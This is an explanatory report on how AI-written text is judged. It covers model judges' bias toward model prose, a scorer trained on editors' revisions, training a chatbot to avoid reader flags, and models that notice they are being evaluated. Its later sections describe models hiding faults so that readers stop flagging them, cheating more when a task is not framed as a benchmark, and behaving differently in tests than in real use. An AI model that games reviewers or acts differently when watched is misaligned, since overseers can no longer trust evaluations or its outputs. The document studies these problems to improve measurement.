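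Those judges were assessing research content, and models had produced everything they read, so a bias towards model prose could not have shown up. It does show up when the comparison includes human writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models wrote sections of real academic papers, and model judges compared them with the human-written originals. The judges preferred the models' versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. *LitReview Arena* (2026) reports a starker mismatch on literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a Qwen model gave people an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490. Under Elo, the rating system used in chess, a gap that large means the judge would be expected to choose GPT-5.2 almost every time. The same judge did moderately well at assessing which literature a review covered.

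Epoch AI found the problem in current models too. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the organisation's standard for employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

Researchers disagree about whether model judges favour their own prose or all model prose. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable extra preference for a judge's own model. A developer can avoid a judge's preference for itself by using a competitor's model, but if all models share a preference for model prose, changing the judge won't help, and the developer needs human texts and human readers to detect the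 bias.

Preference training makes a model's own writing more predictable, and it might also teach the model to favour predictable writing when it judges. Nik Khah (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two small families of open models by having the model from each training stage both write and judge short stories. The stories became more predictable, but the judges' preference for predictable stories barely changed. Training did make the judges more easily swayed by a story's length and by which story came first. When asked which text was "more creative", the trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order. Larger models may behave differently, but because of these results, a developer should present each pair in both orders and include some obvious nonsense as a check.

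None of these studies tested eeriness or sincerity. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, the criterion closest to tone is fluency. Two model judges agreed with experts much more closely than crowd workers did on a summary's coherence, consistency and relevance, but the models' agreement with experts on fluency was below chance. A company that wants a model to judge tone should therefore test it the same way as its human readers, with planted faults, and calculate its d′.

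### A scorer that learned from editors

Another option is to train a scorer on expert judgements. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 paragraphs that models had drafted and professional writers had edited. They treated the edited version as better, and each version also had a quality score from 1 to 10. Their best scorer was a small language model trained to pick the edited version from a pair and to predict the scores. They showed it each pair in both orders so that the order would not reveal the answer.

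They tested it on 4,729 pairs of texts that people had already compared. The table shows how often three systems chose the same text as the people did. Pangram, the commercial detector, isn't meant to judge quality.

| Texts compared | Trained scorer | Pangram | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine texts | 99.8% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Longer stories by people and models | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
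| Model drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Texts by two human writers | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| Chatbot answers judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% | 40.9% |

In the first row, experts preferred the human text, but GPT-4o almost always chose the machine's. In one example, a model judge ranked model-written prose above a passage by Annie Ernaux, the Nobel laureate in literature, and praised its "emotional depth". OpenAI's later model o3 averaged 64.3%.

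The scorer may have achieved its near-perfect result in the first row largely by detecting which text was machine-written, since Pangram did slightly better by doing only that. The comparison of two human writers is a better test of whether the scorer can identify good prose, and there its choices matched the experts' about two times in three. It did no better than chance at predicting what the public liked.

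Chakrabarty and colleagues also checked the scorer with nine professional writers. For each of 100 model drafts, another model produced 20 edited versions, and the scorer picked the one it rated highest. The writers then ranked that version, a randomly chosen edit and the original draft. The scorer's choice had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer could therefore accept the scorer's choice when the difference is large and send close pairs to human readers.

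A later version of the scorer was trained partly on scores based on the writer's standing. The researchers added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, each scored 7.5. The new scorer rated award-winning authors well above all the models. It did so for authors whose work it had not been trained on, so it hadn't merely memorised five styles. But nobody had judged those 180 paragraphs one by one, so the scorer could have learned to recognise prize-winning literary prose, which the energy company doesn't need in its bills.

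For tone, the main limitation is that the editors were improving prose. A scorer trained on their edits might give a low score to "Have a wonderful day!", but it has no access to the name on the account. A scorer for tone would need a new set of edits, made by people who know the company's standard and can see the chatbot's records.

### Training the flag away

Once a company can measure flags, it may be tempted to train its chatbot to avoid them. Training rewards whatever lowers the number of flags, which could be fewer faults or faults that are harder to notice.

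In the example, the company would see flags fall from 240 to 200 per 1,000 replies whether training removed the faults or only hid them. If training removes all 100 faults, the reader flags 20% of the 1,000 sound replies. If it leaves the faults in place but makes them look like sound replies, the reader still flags 20% of all replies. The reader's d′ has then fallen to 0, and a flagged reply is no more likely to contain a fault than one picked at random, which has a 10% chance.

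The reply to the widow could change in just this way. Training might delete "personally" and "Have a wonderful day!" and leave this:

> I'm so sorry for your loss. The account is now in your name, so you won't receive any more bills addressed to your husband.

Readers would probably prefer the new version, but it is still false. The original at least had two odd phrases that might have led someone to check the log.

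Machine-written text can lose the signs that a model wrote it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, detection software rarely flagged excerpts written by fine-tuned models. Readers also liked those excerpts better, so removing the signs can do more than disguise the source.

*Aligning Autoresearch* warns that if a model judge rates slop above human writing, training on its ratings will produce more slop. The researchers automatically adjusted the judge's criteria until it ranked good human sections above the models' versions, and the new criteria also favoured human writing on papers not used in the adjustment. But criteria chosen because they favour human text might reward signs of human authorship as well as quality, and a model trained on them could learn to imitate those signs.

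It is safer to treat flags as a reason to investigate. If readers object to "personally", the company can look for the training examples that taught the model to use it, and for other claims in the same replies that the log doesn't support. It can also keep one group of readers' judgements and all of its log checks out of training. If flags fall but the share of false claims found by the log checks stays the same, the model has learned to please the readers. The company also needs new examples of faults, because those it planted before training may no longer resemble the model's own.

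### Models that suspect a test

Everything so far assumes that a model writes the same way in a test as it does at other times, but current models often notice that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) writes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

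A quick experiment by peralice suggests that the effect can be large. On an artificial task that tempts a model to cheat, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

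OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a substantial one, with correct and wrong descriptions moving the results in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. This may explain peralice's result, since the added line both announced a test and said that it measured behaviour.

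A test of tone could therefore overstate or understate how often readers would flag a model's replies in ordinary use. A model that takes the widow's message for a test of empathy may write more warmly than usual, and one that takes it for a test of accuracy may be unusually careful about the account. A developer can check for this by having readers judge replies to test messages and replies from ordinary use, without telling them which are which. If readers flag 10% of the test replies and 24% of the ordinary ones, the test makes the model's tone look better than it is in ordinary use.

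The energy company avoided most of this problem by choosing replies its chatbot had already written in ordinary use. A developer can't do that with a model it hasn't released, but it can give the model messages that real users sent to an earlier one, with the users' permission and their names removed. These should look less contrived than messages written for a test, though the model may still recognise some of them as a test.
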